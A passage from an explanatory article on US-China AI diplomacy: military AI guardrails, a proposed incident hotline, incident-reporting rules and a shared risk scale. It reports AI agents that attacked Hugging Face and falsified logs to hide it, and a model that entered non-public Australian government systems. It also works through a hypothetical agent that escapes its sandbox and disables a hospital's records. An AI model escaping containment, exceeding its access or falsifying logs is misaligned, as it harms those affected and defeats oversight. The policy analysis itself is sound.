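The larger claims came from American officials and news reports. On 19 November BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but did not make clear whose words these were. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up joint guardrails, but gave no details. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved. The first rule would cover even the aiming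 of a single drone, while the second might cover only something on the scale of an invasion.

Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he was well placed to know what the leaders said. But he was also listing the achievements of the president's trip, and no published Chinese text supports his account, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same commitment. His account is therefore good evidence that the subject came up, but weaker evidence that China considers itself bound.

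If China did agree, the understanding would go well beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional weapons too. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person has to do, since an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in one minute is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

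The G20 summit in Miami begins on 14 December, so as of early December it had added nothing to what the two governments have agreed about AI risks. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, the Greek news site MyPortal reported. If the two meet, trade will leave them less time to discuss AI, because they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027.

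### What an incident channel needs

Commentators often compare the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline opened in 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed when and how to use such contacts. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres, staffed around the clock, for exchanging notices. The United States and China have published no equivalent of either agreement for the AI channel.

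Companies run most advanced AI, so an AI hotline would also need a way for governments to learn of accidents from them. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. The nuclear hotline did not need such a rule because governments own nuclear weapons and can expect to hear of an accident from their own armed forces.

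The United States has no such federal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. A break-in that only exposed data might not qualify. Since November 2025, China has required many organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules mainly concern harm to an organisation's own network, so they would help more if a Chinese company were attacked than if its AI agent attacked someone else.

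The two governments would then need to set a threshold for notices, high enough that minor faults don't overwhelm officials but low enough that they hear about problems before people are hurt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

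Each side would also need technical staff who can tell whether an alert is credible, and a way to protect secrets. An explanation of how an agent escaped could reveal what the model can do or identify an unfixed software flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information. The two sides could reduce the problem by separating the first warning from the explanation. The warning would need to include only the time, the affected addresses and whether the agent was still running.

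### A worked example

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that is supposed to have no internet access. The agent gets online anyway, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu to use its computers, and disables the patient records. The table shows what would have to happen next.

| Step | What has to happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company realises its agent has escaped | Depends on the company's own monitoring |
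| Report | The company tells the federal government | No general federal duty |
| Decision | Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to report to China | No published threshold |
| Contact | An American official reaches a Chinese one who can act | Channel agreed, but no published staffing |
| Warning | The message helps the hospital find and remove the agent | No published rules on content or secrecy |
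| Response | China checks the warning and holds off retaliating | No published understanding |
| Follow-up | The company finds the cause and fixes it | No published duty to tell China |

The detection step could already take too long. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In the Chengdu case, Chinese investigators could spend a week examining an intrusion from American servers before anyone in Washington knew the cause. They might reasonably conclude that American spies were attacking a hospital.

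A prompt warning might not convince China either, because real spies could also claim that a rogue agent was responsible. China would want evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The channel would work better if the two sides' technical staff already knew each other and had exchanged information about smaller incidents.

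China might also fail to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests both see a problem. If a Chinese AI agent had broken into an American hospital, a Chinese official would have to report an embarrassing failure first to superiors and then to a rival government.

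### A shared scale of risks

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (summarised by EconoTimes) that the two countries have no common criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank widely regarded as close to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries adopt a shared scale of AI risks and responses as a remedy.

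At the lowest level of such a scale, for example, an AI agent might visit a website it was told to avoid, and officials would mention this at their next routine meeting. If an agent disrupted a hospital, a middle-level incident, officials would have to call within hours. At the highest level, an agent would have entered a nuclear command system, and the leaders would speak at once. An agreed rule would make it easier for officials to make an embarrassing call, and the government receiving it would know what to expect.

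Nuclear accidents have been rated on a similar scale, with seven levels, since 1990. The main difficulty is that nobody knows at first how bad an accident is. Japanese officials, for example, provisionally rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later. With AI, officials would also have an incentive to choose a low rating, because a high one would mean admitting a serious failure. A scale based only on harm would also leave out near misses, such as an agent that escapes but damages nothing, and engineers may learn the most from these.

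CICIR's proposal suggests that some Chinese security specialists want more than a telephone line. It isn't Chinese government policy, but an institute with CICIR's connections is unlikely to promote an idea that Beijing finds unacceptable.

### Does rivalry prevent agreement or motivate it?

Sullivan thinks diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. Terrorists could use AI to attack either country, military AI could start a war by accident, and a powerful system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Each country can be hurt by the other's mistakes, so talking serves its own interests. Sullivan is defending a policy he helped to run, but he acknowledges that it is difficult, because a government can count missiles but not algorithms, and the same model can be used for both science and war. He adds that competing private companies build the technology in the United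 States, so diplomats have to involve them as well.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also supports dialogue but expects less from it than Sullivan does. He told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be near the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. McGuire still thinks dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

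The record gives each of them some support. The two governments have kept talking despite their rivalry, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Rivalry also makes a channel for communicating about incidents more valuable. When an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have had far more reason to in the same position.

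But nothing the two governments have published requires a developer to delay, test or limit a model. Trump has resisted guardrails in order to protect the American lead. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Competition with China can't explain all of this reluctance. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States also refused to sign a broad declaration on AI that China and many American allies signed. Trump objects to international rules on AI in general, so he might resist binding limits even if China were far behind.

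Beijing's friendliness may have as much to do with trade as with safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China badly needs to stop escalating American export controls, which gives it a reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. Promising to discuss AI is a way to do that while conceding little. Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times, thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

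Rivalry therefore seems to encourage agreements that reduce the danger of misunderstanding and discourage any that would slow a country down. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would help show how far this pattern holds. It wouldn't slow developers much, but each government would have to reveal to the other how it looks for dangerous AI abilities, and perhaps which ones it doesn't know how to find.
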